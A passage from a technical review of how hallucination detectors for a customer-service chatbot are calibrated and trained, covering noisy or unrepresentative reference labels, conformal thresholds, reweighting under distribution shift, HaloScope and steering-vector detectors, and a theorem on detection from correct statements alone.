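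Even with a known noise rate, the guarantees need a lot of data. Penso and colleagues add a safety margin of √(ln(4/δ) / (2nh²)), where n is the number of labels, h = (1 − ε) / (1 + ε), ε is the noise rate, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 10% noise and δ = 10%, the margin is 1.7 percentage points for 10,000 labels and 5.2 points for 1,000. The larger margin is more than a 5% target allows. They found the margin overcautious, and without it their method still reached the desired coverage on images. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) restates the method, which still requires a known or estimated noise level.

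### Applications to language models

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used Label-Trim to clean a set of language model outputs. The 1,000 calibration prompts of Li and colleagues would be a natural place to try it. At their 10% target, the theorem would allow 100 checks. But each prompt has 20 sampled answers, so a checker might have to read 2,000 answers. Their method also combines several scores, and the most suspicious prompts may differ from one score to another.

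The closest experiments add errors to calibration labels and measure the effect. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters false claims out of image descriptions written by a vision-language model, and aims to limit the errors that remain. Randomly flipping 15% of the claim labels raised the abstention rate from 25% to 77% and lowered the measured risk from 5.4% to under 0.1%. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates judge models that choose the better of two responses and can abstain. With up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped, the error rate stayed below its 10% target, but many of the judges abstained on almost every comparison.

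In both cases, label errors made the system withhold more outputs, whereas errors in a reference set usually make a hallucination detector flag fewer. The effects differ because these two methods limit the error rate among accepted outputs, while the detector limits the false alarm rate among correct ones. Label errors make either rate look higher than it is. The two methods respond by accepting fewer outputs, which protects users, and the detector responds by flagging fewer, which lets more hallucinations reach them.

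*Noisy but Valid* (2026) comes closest to a noise-model correction for language models. It tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit alpha when an imperfect judge labels most of the outputs. It estimates the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) from a small human-labelled set, then compares the judged failure rate with FPR + (TPR − FPR) × alpha. If the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes as failures, a model that fails 10% of the time appears to fail 18% of the time, so for an alpha of 10% the test compares the judged failure rate with 18%. This corrects a verdict on the whole model, but setting a detector's threshold would also require knowing how the judge's mistakes vary with the detector score.

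## When the reference outputs are correct but unrepresentative

Even if the company has checked all 1,000 answers in its reference set and every one is true, the detector can raise four times as many false alarms as the target allows. This happens when high-scoring correct answers are less likely to enter the set than low-scoring ones, which makes the threshold too low.

### Missing high scores

In the extreme case, a filter keeps only the lowest-scoring fraction k of correct outputs. A share 1 − alpha of the kept outputs lies below the threshold, which is k × (1 − alpha) of all correct outputs. The rest lie above it, so

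F = 1 − k × (1 − alpha).

In the running example, 84% of correct outputs score below 1. If the reference set includes only those outputs, the threshold for a 5% target false-alarm rate is 0.84 instead of 1.645, and the actual false-alarm rate across all correct outputs is 20%. The detector also catches 88% of false answers instead of 63.9%. If 27% of the company's 10,000 answers are false, staff would read about 1,465 false alarms instead of 365 and would catch about 645 more false answers.

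A stricter target hardly helps because the threshold cannot exceed the highest reference score, which is 1. Any detector that flags outputs above the threshold therefore has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − k, or 16%. By contrast, moderate contamination can raise it only slightly.

Real filters rarely cut off at one score. More generally,

F = alpha × (share of all correct outputs kept) / (share kept among correct outputs above the threshold).

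If a filter keeps 70% of correct outputs overall but only 20% of those scoring above the detector's threshold, a threshold set for 5% false alarms on the kept outputs will flag 17.5% of all correct outputs. If the filter discards correct outputs at random, it keeps the same share of both groups, and the false alarm rate stays at 5% however many it discards.

### Filters that use the detector's own samples

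Li and colleagues use the same 20 samples to filter prompts for the reference set by agreement and to measure disagreement for the detector's scores, so the filter and the scores are closely tied. If the comparison with the stored answer is always accurate and all right answers share one meaning, a prompt's discrete semantic entropy is lowest when its wrong answers all share a meaning and highest when they all differ.

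| Right answers out of 20 | Lowest entropy (nats) | Highest entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 17 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

No prompt in the reference set can score above 0.39, while a prompt with 12 right answers scores at least 0.67. With 1,000 references, that prompt's p-value is 1/1,001, so at any target of 0.1% or more the detector flags every answer to it, including the 60% that are right.

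Li and colleagues do not test for this. Their labelling procedure puts every prompt that fails the filter into the hallucinating group, so flagging the 12-of-20 prompt counts as a detection. They measure false alarms only on held-out prompts that passed the same filter. This is consistent with their aim of finding prompts likely to produce hallucinations, and a company might well want a warning about a question its chatbot gets wrong 40% of the time. But their 10% false-alarm rate does not mean the detector flags 10% of correct answers.

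The gap can be large. Imagine 100 questions, of which 65 pass the filter and are always answered correctly, 20 are answered correctly 60% of the time, and 15 are never answered correctly. If each question is asked once, about 77 answers are correct, 65 to questions that passed and about 12 to questions that didn't. At a 10% target, the detector flags 6.5 of the 65 and all 12 of the rest. The false-alarm rate is then 10% when counted by prompt, as Li and colleagues do, but 24% when counted by correct answer.

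In practice, word matching also accepts near misses, such as a mixture of "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D". These have high entropy and raise the threshold again. In the running example, if the correct references all score below 1 and false references with a mean score of 2 make up 7.8% of the set, the two mistakes cancel and the threshold returns to 1.645. A company that measured a false-alarm rate of 5% would have no reason to suspect either problem, but the mistakes could stop cancelling with the next batch of questions.

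The company can remove the link by filtering answers instead of questions. It draws one answer to each question, keeps it if it is right, and then scores it. A question that the chatbot gets right 12 times in 20 enters the set with a probability of 60%, which is also how often the chatbot answers it correctly in use. Of the 77 references in the example, 12 would come from such questions, and the false-alarm rate would be 10% as intended. The detector would flag about 64% of the answers to those questions instead of all of them. Villani and colleagues' oracle already grades single answers, so their reference sets do not have this fault.

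### Easier questions

Even a filter that treats all correct answers alike cannot correct for the choice of questions. The company might take its reference questions from its help page, where they are short and clearly worded, while customers write long messages about unusual cases. In the running example, if correct answers to customers score 0.5 higher on average than the reference answers, the threshold of 1.645 wrongly flags 12.6% of them. If they score 1 higher, it wrongly flags 26%.

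*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) reports a measurement of this kind, but for a different error. Its method certifies the opening part of a model's reasoning and aims for that part to contain errors in at most 5% of cases. When the researchers trained and calibrated it on arithmetic problems and applied it to the word problems of GSM8K, the error rate was 14.8%. When they trained and calibrated it on GSM8K and applied it to the arithmetic problems, the rate was 5.1%. Part of the failure may come from the score, which they also trained on the arithmetic problems. The asymmetry would be expected if the arithmetic problems were easier, but two domains are too few to establish a rule.

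### Another domain or another length

The clearest evidence on false alarms comes from detectors built for other tasks. *ConformalGuard* (2026) calibrates classifiers of unwanted email on legitimate messages, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. A BERT classifier calibrated on legitimate Enron emails flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails in another collection, SpamAssassin (about 17 of 801). With Claude as the scorer, the same change of source gave a rate of 0.6%. The effect of a shift therefore depends on the score as well as the data, so an estimate from one detector cannot be reused for another.

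*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tests detectors that use a language model's internal activations to tell whether the model is complying with a request, on every ordered pair of 20 domains. A threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate in one domain gave a median rate of 7% in another, but the rate was at least 26% in the worst twentieth of the pairs. The average AUROC barely fell, from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains, so a company that checked only the AUROC in a new domain would probably conclude that its detector had transferred well.

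*HalluScan* reports how well hallucination detectors' thresholds transfer between domains, but it uses F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations had an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on other such domains and 0.06 on commonsense questions. Most of this gap reflects differences in how common hallucinations are, as *HalluScan* concludes. In the scientific domain, 93% of answers were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% of the commonsense answers. A detector with D = 57% and F = 10% in both domains would have an F1 of 0.72 on the scientific questions and 0.21 on the commonsense ones.

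An F1 of 0.06 is lower still, and close to the 0.05 that comes from flagging every answer. A detector with that score that caught all five commonsense hallucinations would also have flagged about 157 of the 195 correct answers. These thresholds maximised F1 on data where nearly every answer was false, and flagging nearly everything scores well on such data. A threshold set from correct outputs avoids that problem.

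Li and colleagues present more encouraging evidence in an earlier version of their paper, where they drew 3,000 reference prompts from CoQA and TriviaQA combined and tested on each set separately. Using this mixture instead of 1,000 references from the matching set raised detection from 68% to 71% for DeepSeek-v2-Lite on CoQA but lowered it from 82% to 78% for Mistral-7B on TriviaQA. They conclude that references from another distribution can help. However, they adjusted the limits of their procedure until the measured false-alarm rate was 10%, which removes any miscalibration that the mixing caused. The experiment therefore supports mixing for ranking prompts but does not test it for setting a threshold.

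Sometimes the score itself fails in a new domain. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tests classifiers built on individual neurons and finds that they transfer poorly between domains, in some cases doing worse than chance. Moving the threshold cannot fix a score that rates correct answers as more likely to be hallucinated than false ones. The paper recommends collecting new labels and retraining the classifier for each domain.

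Answer length can shift a threshold even when the subject stays the same. If the score is an answer's highest token entropy and token entropies are independent, a threshold that flags 5% of correct five-token answers flags 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of correct twenty-token ones. A threshold that flags 5% of correct twenty-token answers flags only 1.3% of correct five-token ones. If the score is instead the mean token entropy, it varies less for longer answers, so a threshold set on short answers would flag too few long ones.

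### A newer version of the model

When the company upgrades its chatbot, the old reference answers may still be true, but their scores come from the old model. Suppose the new version is more confident and every score in the running example halves. The AUROC stays at 0.92, but with the old threshold of 1.645, false alarms fall from 5% to 0.05% and detection falls from 63.9% to about 10%. Halving the threshold restores both rates. If the scores had doubled instead, the old threshold would have flagged 21% of correct answers.

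Changes of scale like this are plausible. Simhi and colleagues found that instruction tuning greatly increased the first-token probabilities of a Mistral model's errors, and it may well do the same for correct answers. No published study appears to measure how much the false-alarm rate changes when an operator upgrades a chatbot and keeps the old threshold. The company can rerun its own reference questions through the new version, but it must also check the new answers, since some that used to be right may now be wrong.

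### Two groups behind one average

A threshold can meet its target on average but miss it badly for particular kinds of question. Suppose three-quarters of the company's correct answers concern opening hours and one-quarter concern refunds. Opening-hours answers have a mean score of 0 and refund answers a mean of 1.37, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reference set with the same proportions gives a threshold of 2.33 at a 5% target. The detector then flags 1% of the correct opening-hours answers and 17% of the correct refund answers, which is 5% overall (0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 17%).

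The table assumes 7,300 correct answers, and false answers that score 2 higher than the correct ones in their group.

| Group | Correct answers | False alarms, shared threshold | Detection, shared threshold | False alarms, separate thresholds | Detection, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 5,475 | 55 (1%) | 37% | 274 (5%) | 64% |
| Refunds | 1,825 | 310 (17%) | 85% | 91 (5%) | 64% |

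The shared threshold and the separate thresholds both produce 365 false alarms. If the false answers are split between the groups in the same three-to-one ratio, separate thresholds raise overall detection from 49% to 64%. With the shared threshold, most false alarms are on answers about refunds, while nearly two-thirds of the false answers about opening hours reach customers unflagged.

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) uses a separate threshold for each class of numerical claim that agents make in a simulated electricity grid. One learned agent forecasts supply and demand, another estimates voltages, and a small language model decides how to use batteries and when to curtail renewable generation. The agents' claims fall into six classes, such as load forecasts and voltage estimates. *GridAnchor* computes each claim's conformal p-value using only correct references from the same class.

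When Bahi and Masrur pooled all the claims into one class, the overall false-alarm rate was 5.00% at a 5% target, but the rate ranged from 0.6% to 26.0% across the six kinds of claim. With separate classes, the range narrowed to 4.8–7.7%. This comparison used a single random seed.

Bahi and Masrur also moved the detector to another simulated grid. The false alarm rate was 5.01% with a new reference set from that grid, and it averaged 5.97% over three seeds with the old one. The shift was mild, but they advise recalibrating after any change of agents, meters or network layout.

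Even with separate classes, the detector flagged 16.74% of correct claims that shared a time step with a hallucinated one, compared with 5.07% at time steps without injected hallucinations. The score measures how well the claims fit together physically, so a false claim makes the correct claims at the same step look suspicious. A chatbot detector that scores each sentence using the whole answer could have a similar problem. If its reference sentences all came from fully correct answers, it might often flag true sentences in partly false answers.

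Every class needs enough references of its own. With 25 references and a 5% target, the actual false-alarm rate averages 3.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so using very small classes may replace a known bias with a large random error. The company must also be able to recognise the class before anyone has checked the answer. "Questions about refunds" works as a class, but "questions that the chatbot finds hard" works only if something in the question reveals the difficulty.

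### Reweighting the references

If the reference set covers the right kinds of question in the wrong proportions, the company can give some references more weight. The weight is the likelihood ratio r, which is how common a kind of input is in use divided by how common it is in the reference set. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt this approach to sets of candidate answers. Applied to a detector, it gives the p-value

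p = (r + sum of r_i over references scoring at least as high) / (r + sum of r_i over all references),

where r belongs to the new output and r_i to reference i. With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose 90 of 100 references concern opening hours and 10 concern refunds, but correct answers in use are split evenly between the two topics. Each reference's weight is its topic's share of correct answers in use divided by its share of the references, which is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for opening hours and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for refunds. One opening-hours reference and two refund references score at least as high as a new refund answer. The ordinary p-value is 4/101, or 4.0%, so the detector flags the answer at a 5% target. The weighted p-value is (5 + 0.56 + 10) / (5 + 50 + 50), or 14.8%, so the answer passes.

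Usually nobody knows the ratio, but a classifier can estimate it from unlabelled questions. The company trains the classifier to tell reference questions from questions in use and computes

r = [P(in use) / P(reference)] × [number of reference questions / number of questions in use],

where the probabilities are the classifier's estimates for the question at hand.

A hallucination detector's references are correct outputs, but the questions in use include some that the chatbot gets wrong. Suppose customers ask equally often about opening hours and refunds, and the chatbot answers 95% and 50% of these questions correctly. Refunds then make up half of the questions but only 34% of the correct answers, so a ratio estimated from all questions gives the refund references too much weight. If refund answers score higher than those about opening hours, the threshold will be too high, and the detector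 will raise fewer false alarms than intended but miss more errors.

Weighted calibration also assumes that similar questions lead to the same distribution of answers and scores in both settings, which a new model version would violate. It needs the references to overlap with the new data as well. If a filter has removed all correct answers that score above 1, weighting cannot restore them. In the email study, a classifier could tell the source of a message with 97.7% accuracy, which leaves very few references that resemble the new data.

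When overlap is poor, the new output's weight can be much larger than all the reference weights combined. If r is 1,000 and the reference weights add up to 100, the p-value is at least 91%, and the detector never flags such an output. To reduce this problem, Lin and colleagues estimate the ratio from an embedding of each prompt, a list of a few hundred numbers that represents its meaning. They also replace the new output's weight with a fixed value, by default the largest weight in the reference set. In the refund example this value is 5, so the lowest possible p-value is 5/105, or 4.8%.

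They tested the method on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and report more reliable coverage than standard calibration, especially under large shifts. Coverage is the share of questions for which the candidate set contains the right answer. The result is promising for detectors because the weighting works the same way, but it doesn't measure false alarms.

### An unknown mixture of groups

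The company may know which groups exist without knowing how often each will come up next month. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, adjust the threshold for each input. A classifier estimates the probability λ_k that the input belongs to group k. The procedure then finds the lowest threshold q for which

Σ λ_k × m_k(q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − alpha,

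where n_k is the number of references in group k and m_k(q) is how many of them score at most q.

With large reference sets, the thresholds in the two-group example are 1.645 for opening hours and 3.02 for refunds. If a message has a 30% probability of being about opening hours and a 70% probability of being about refunds, the combined threshold is about 2.84. The guarantee can hold with an imperfect classifier, but the estimated probabilities must be right on average for every mixture that might occur. A simpler version averages the probabilities over a batch of inputs and uses one threshold for the batch.

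Another version needs no group labels. It keeps the references whose embeddings are most similar to the new input's and gives the closest ones more weight. The method assumes that similar inputs belong to the same group, and the team supports it with experiments instead of a proof.

In tests that mixed 26 groups of ImageNet photographs in 100 different proportions, the methods that use group labels kept coverage at the 95% target. Standard calibration fell short for some mixtures. The version without labels met the target for most mixtures, but its results varied more than those of the methods with labels.

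The team also tested the label-free version on hallucinations, using LLaMA-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA and GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. They calibrated on hallucinated answers to control the detection rate, as Sinha did. Across 100 mixtures of the two question sets, both the standard and the adaptive thresholds roughly met the target on average, but the detection rate varied less with the adaptive ones. A company could run the same procedure on correct references to control false alarms. However, trivia and mathematics questions are easy to tell apart, and customers' questions may not be.

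### Declining to decide

If a new question resembles nothing in the reference set, the company can ignore the threshold and send the answer straight to staff. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) test for this in *SConU* by computing a conformal p-value, with the entropy of the model's predictions as the score. If the p-value is low, the system declines to answer. A stricter version counts a reference only if calibrating on the other references produces a candidate set that contains that reference's correct answer.

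SConU also calculates the lowest error rate that a calibration set can support. If 56 of 200 calibration questions have no correct answer among their samples, no choice among the samples can bring the expected error rate below 56/201, or about 28%.

The experiment used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The researchers calibrated on psychology questions and aimed for candidate sets that missed the right answer at most 28% of the time. On mathematics questions, the sets missed it 83% of the time. After the test removed the outliers, the sets missed it on 15% of the remaining mathematics questions. This improvement applies only to the questions the system still answered, so its value depends on how many it declined.

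SConU is less useful for a hallucination detector than it appears from these numbers, because its basic p-value has the same formula as the detector's own. If the detector also scores uncertainty, the same result that triggers an abstention also flags the answer. A correct answer to an unfamiliar question can get the same low p-value as a confabulated answer to a familiar one.

The company would do better to test the question instead. It could measure how far each question's embedding lies from those of the nearest reference questions, and decline to answer when that distance is unusually large. This would also catch unfamiliar questions that the chatbot answers confidently. At a 5% level, the test would send about 5% of familiar questions to staff, in addition to the detector's false alarms.

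To find out whether a mismatch matters, the company needs verified answers from current use. If it checks recent refund answers until it has 100 correct ones, and the detector has flagged 17 of those, the false-alarm rate for refunds is probably between 11% and 26%. If 27% of refund answers are wrong, finding 100 correct ones takes about 137 checks, or a little over 11 hours. The company can also use those 100 answers as a new reference set for refunds, but it would need other answers to test a threshold set from them.

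## Training detectors and fitting probabilities on presumed labels

In most of the methods so far, presumed-correct answers only set the threshold for an existing score. A company can also use presumed labels to train the score or convert it into a probability. Errors in the labels then affect how the detector ranks answers, and moving the threshold can't fix a bad ranking.

### Splitting unlabelled answers in two

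Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, start from the unlabelled answers that any deployed model produces. They describe these as a mixture,

P(unlabelled) = (1 − π) × P(true) + π × P(hallucinated),

where π is the unknown share of hallucinations. An unfiltered reference set is the same mixture, with π as its contamination rate. HaloScope tries to separate the two parts and then trains a classifier on them:

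1. Run each question and answer through the language model and record the hidden state at the last token, a list of several thousand numbers from one of the middle layers.
2. Subtract the average hidden state, and find the few directions along which the hidden states vary most.
3. Give each answer a membership score, (1/k) Σ σ_j × (f · v_j)². Here f is the answer's centred hidden state, v_j is the j-th of the k main directions, and σ_j is a weight that is larger for directions with more variation.
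4. Presume that answers above a cut-off are false and that the rest are correct.
5. Train a small neural network to tell the two sets apart, and use its output as the detector score.

Suppose there is one main direction, with three correct answers at position 0 and a false one at position 4. The average position is 1, so the squared distances from it are 1, 1, 1 and 9. Any cut-off between 1 and 9 isolates the false answer.

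The table gives the AUROC for Llama-2-7B-chat. The middle row shows the best score among ten alternatives to HaloScope for each question set. Some of these alternatives need ten samples per question, while HaloScope needs one.

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.764 | 0.940 |
| Best alternative | 0.680 | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.804 |
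| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.739 |

HaloScope's lead was 11 to 14 points on two datasets and less than 2 points on the others. One of the two large leads was on TruthfulQA, whose questions elicit common misconceptions that scores measuring variation tend to miss. A classifier trained on true labels for the same answers reached 0.810 there, only slightly more than HaloScope.

These results are less precise than they look, because the TruthfulQA test set had only about 200 questions, and a second random split gave 0.764. The method also relies on some labels. Du and colleagues used 100 labelled pairs to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off.

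Du and colleagues tested distribution shift by taking the main directions from one question set and using them to split the answers to another. With directions from TriviaQA, the AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.763, almost as high as with directions from TruthfulQA itself. But they trained the classifier on TruthfulQA answers in both cases. A company that trained on help-page questions and then scored customers' messages would also be applying the classifier to a new kind of question, which is a harder test. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a drastic shift between the unlabelled data and the test data still hurts the method.

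### The smaller group looks abnormal

The membership score measures distance from the average in either direction, so the group farther from the average scores higher. If the averages of the two groups are a distance d apart and π is the share of false answers, the overall average lies π × d from the correct group and (1 − π) × d from the false one. False answers are therefore farther from the average when they are the minority. If one correct answer is at position 0 and three false ones are at position 4, the average is 3, and the squared distances are 9, 1, 1 and 1. HaloScope would label the correct answer false and the false ones correct.

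The next table shows the same effect in the running example. Positions along a single main direction have mean 0 for correct answers and 2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of false answers (π) | AUROC of the distance from the average |
|---|---|
| close to 0% | 0.86 |
| 4% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.81 |
| 27% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 78% | 0.26 |

The position itself has an AUROC of 0.92 in every row, but using it requires knowing which end is the false one.

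Du and colleagues say they expect most answers to be truthful, but the small models in *HalluScan* got 93% of their TruthfulQA answers wrong. The method may work better on real hidden states than this simple model predicts. If false answers are also more spread out than correct ones, they can remain farther from the average even when they are the majority. A hundred labelled answers would be enough to reveal a full reversal.

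### How a wrong split confirms itself

Even when false answers are rare, the main direction may be unrelated to truth. Suppose 750 of the company's 1,000 answers concern opening hours, 150 of them false, and 250 concern refunds, 120 of them false. Refund answers are longer, so their hidden states lie farthest from the average, and the first split labels all 250 as false and the other 750 as true. These labels are correct for 720 of the 1,000 answers.

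The classifier then learns to recognise refund questions. It flags 120 of the 270 false answers (44%) and 130 of the 730 correct ones (18%), for an AUROC of 0.63. But if the company tests it against the presumed labels, the AUROC is 1. Another round of training wouldn't help, because the classifier would give the answers the same labels with more confidence.

Labelling errors would do less harm if they were unrelated to the content of the answers. The classifier would find no pattern in them, and with enough data it could still rank the answers well. But the errors in this example vary with the topic, which is easy to infer from the hidden states.

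Du and colleagues measured how much the first split matters by replacing their membership score with other scores. The table compares the AUROC of each score with that of a classifier trained on the split that score produced. SelfCheckGPT checks an answer against further samples, and the logical-consistency method trains a classifier to give a statement and its negation opposite truth values.

| Score used for the first split | TruthfulQA, score alone | TruthfulQA, after training | TyDiQA-GP, score alone | TyDiQA-GP, after training |
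|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.622 | 0.660 | 0.739 | 0.771 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.530 | 0.574 | 0.488 | 0.525 |
| Logical consistency | 0.680 | 0.691 | 0.804 | 0.828 |

Training added 1 to 5 points each time. This gain is useful but much smaller than the differences between the starting scores, so detectors that started from a poor split still performed poorly after training.

### A few labels and a steering vector

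In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) start with 32 real labels for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of three other question sets. They argue that a model's ordinary hidden states separate true and false answers poorly because training rewards fluent text. To improve the separation, they add a steering vector (about 4,000 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B) to the hidden state of every token at one layer. They do this only when scoring a finished answer, so the model's answers stay the same.

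The later layers transform the altered states. The method takes the last token's final state, scales it to length 1 and calls the result r. It compares r with two prototypes, μ_true and μ_false, which are running averages of r for the two classes. The probability that the answer is true is

exp(κ μ_true · r) / (exp(κ μ_true · r) + exp(κ μ_false · r)),

with κ = 10. If r has a similarity of 0.6 with the true prototype and 0.4 with the false one, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the steering vector to make the known labels as probable as possible.

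The second stage gives every unlabelled answer a pseudo-label, a presumed label based on the model's own probabilities. It does this by solving an optimal transport problem, which keeps the labels as close as possible to those probabilities while making the overall shares of true and false match the labelled set. If 12 of the 32 labelled answers are false, it labels about 37.5% of the others false, starting with those that look most doubtful. The solution raises the probabilities to the 20th power before balancing them, so even a 60–40 answer gets an almost certain label.

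With only 32 answers, the true share of false ones could be anywhere from about 21% to 56%. This uncertainty mattered little on TruthfulQA, where forcing equal shares gave an AUROC of 0.832 and using the true shares gave 0.843, probably in part because the method discards most pseudo-labels. It keeps the 128 answers whose pseudo-label agrees best with the model's probability, adds them to the labelled ones and trains again.

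The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| Classifier on ordinary hidden states, all answers labelled | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| Prototypes without a steering vector, few labels | 0.522 | 0.508 | 0.541 | 0.508 |
| The same, plus pseudo-labels | 0.520 | 0.502 | 0.571 | 0.521 |
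| Steering vector, few labels | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| The same, plus pseudo-labels | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| Steering vector, all answers labelled | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

Pseudo-labels added 3 to 5 points when the first stage already worked. When it performed near chance, they made almost no difference on three datasets and added 3 points on SciQ. Most of the improvement over HaloScope came from the steering vector and the few real labels, before pseudo-labels were added.

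Park and colleagues also used 100 labelled answers to tune the method, so it needed 132 labels in total on TruthfulQA. At five minutes each, checking them would take 11 hours, which the company could probably manage.

HaloScope's advantage partly disappeared on this newer model. Perplexity, which needs no training, scored 0.714 on TruthfulQA and 0.763 on TriviaQA, marginally better than HaloScope, though it did much worse on the other two sets. Labelling answers with GPT-4o instead of a text-similarity measure also lowered HaloScope's AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B on TruthfulQA from 0.813 to 0.634, while the steering vector's stayed at 0.87.

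Accurate pseudo-labels can still be unhelpful. When Park and colleagues used their smallest selection of TriviaQA answers, every pseudo-label was right, but the AUROC was 0.783, lower than the 0.808 they got without pseudo-labels. The most confident answers were perhaps too easy or too similar to be useful for training. With 128 answers, 89% of the pseudo-labels were right and the AUROC rose to 0.840. With the largest selection, 87% were right and the AUROC fell to 0.810.

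In another test, they flipped correct pseudo-labels on TruthfulQA until 25% were wrong. The AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.813, about what the detector achieves without pseudo-labels. Errors that are tied to a topic, like the refund answers above, could do more damage than flipped labels.

They also tested the complete detector on a question set it wasn't trained on, which is a stricter test than HaloScope's. A steering vector trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.798 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.840 for one trained on TriviaQA itself.

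Both studies measure only ranking, so the company would still have to set a threshold. It shouldn't base the threshold on HaloScope's presumed-correct set. The split has already removed the answers that look most unusual from that set, so the threshold would be too low, as with other filters that remove high scores.

### Fitting a detector to correct outputs alone

If the company distrusts the presumed-false set, it can fit a detector to presumed-correct answers and flag whatever lies far from them. A simple version averages their hidden states and measures how far a new answer is from that average. The Mahalanobis distance also allows for the fact that correct answers vary more in some directions than in others:

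distance = √((h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)),

where h is the new hidden state, m is the average and S is the covariance matrix of the reference states. Suppose correct answers have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, with no correlation between the two. An answer that is 1 unit from the average in both directions has a distance of √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06, nearly all of it from the second direction.

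Errors in the reference set pull m towards the false answers. In one dimension, the effect is the same as for HaloScope's membership score, so the table of AUROCs above applies here, with the contamination rate in place of π. At 10% contamination the AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.81, and at 27% it falls to 0.70. Contamination therefore affects both the threshold and the AUROC, whereas with a fixed score it moves only the threshold.

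The selection rule also affects the score. If the company keeps only answers on which repeated samples agree, m describes the answers to easy questions, and correct answers to difficult questions will look abnormal. A routine answer with the wrong refund period may also be very close to the average, because the distance measures how unfamiliar an answer is, and false answers can be familiar.

With 1,000 reference answers and hidden states of about 4,000 numbers, S has no inverse, so the company must reduce the number of dimensions or simplify S. It should also set the threshold on a second batch of answers, because those used to compute m and S lie closer to m than new ones do.

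### What correct statements alone can't settle

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a detector on correct statements alone fails in most settings. The proof uses a countable list of possible statements and a collection of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. K is the set of true statements in the actual world, and G is the set of statements that the language model can produce.

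The detector receives statements from K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but each one must eventually appear. It can check whether a statement belongs to G or to any of the possible worlds. After each statement, it must output a verdict on whether G contains anything outside K. It succeeds if, for every K, G and order, its verdict is always right from some point on.

A refund policy shows how this can fail. Let statement n be "the shop accepts refund requests on day n". In one world the shop always accepts requests, and in the others it accepts them only up to some last day, which can be any number. The chatbot produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one without a limit.

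Suppose the detector keeps receiving statement 1. If the limit were one day, this would be the only true statement, so a successful detector must eventually report a hallucination. Statement 2 then arrives, and statements 1 and 2 repeat until the detector, which must now allow for a two-day limit, reports a hallucination again. Statement 3 follows, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so the shop has no limit and the chatbot never hallucinated, yet the detector has reported a hallucination infinitely often. A detector that never reported one would be wrong in every world with a limit.

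The difficulty disappears in the second version of the problem, where every possible statement eventually arrives labelled true or false. The detector reports a hallucination once the chatbot produces a statement labelled false. If the limit is 30 days, statement 31 arrives labelled false and the chatbot produces it, so the detector reports a hallucination and never has to withdraw the report. If there is no limit, no false label ever arrives, so the detector never reports one. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this rule works for every countable collection of worlds.

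Under their negative theorem, detection from correct statements is possible exactly when the detector could also identify K, the true world. If it can identify K, it can compare G with K statement by statement. Conversely, a working detector can be used to identify K. One takes the candidate worlds that contain all the statements so far, runs the detector on each as if it were G, and chooses the first one the detector accepts. The examples eventually rule out candidates that lack a true statement, and the detector rules out those that contain a false one.

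Identification was already known to require that every world have a finite "tell-tale" set of true statements that no smaller world in the collection contains. The world without a refund limit has none, because any finite list of days also fits some limit. (The example that Karbasi and colleagues give, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, does not in fact illustrate the impossibility. The smallest number received so far eventually identifies the world.)

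The theorem doesn't rule out useful statistical detectors. It requires a perfect verdict, in every possible world, on everything the model could produce, so even one false statement among infinitely many matters. The company would be happy to catch 64% of false answers to its own customers' questions. Its detector can also use information that the theorem leaves out, such as token entropies and hidden states, which often differ between correct and false answers. The theorem is also compatible with conformal thresholds, which limit false alarms without guaranteeing that any false answers are detected.

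The positive result doesn't say how many false examples a detector needs, and it assumes that every label is right. If the shop accepts requests for 30 days but someone labels statement 20 false, the rule will wrongly classify a chatbot that produces only statements 1 to 30 as hallucinating, and no later example will change that. HaloScope's presumed-false answers therefore can't replace the verified ones in the theorem. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy false examples as an open question.

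### Probabilities fitted to presumed labels

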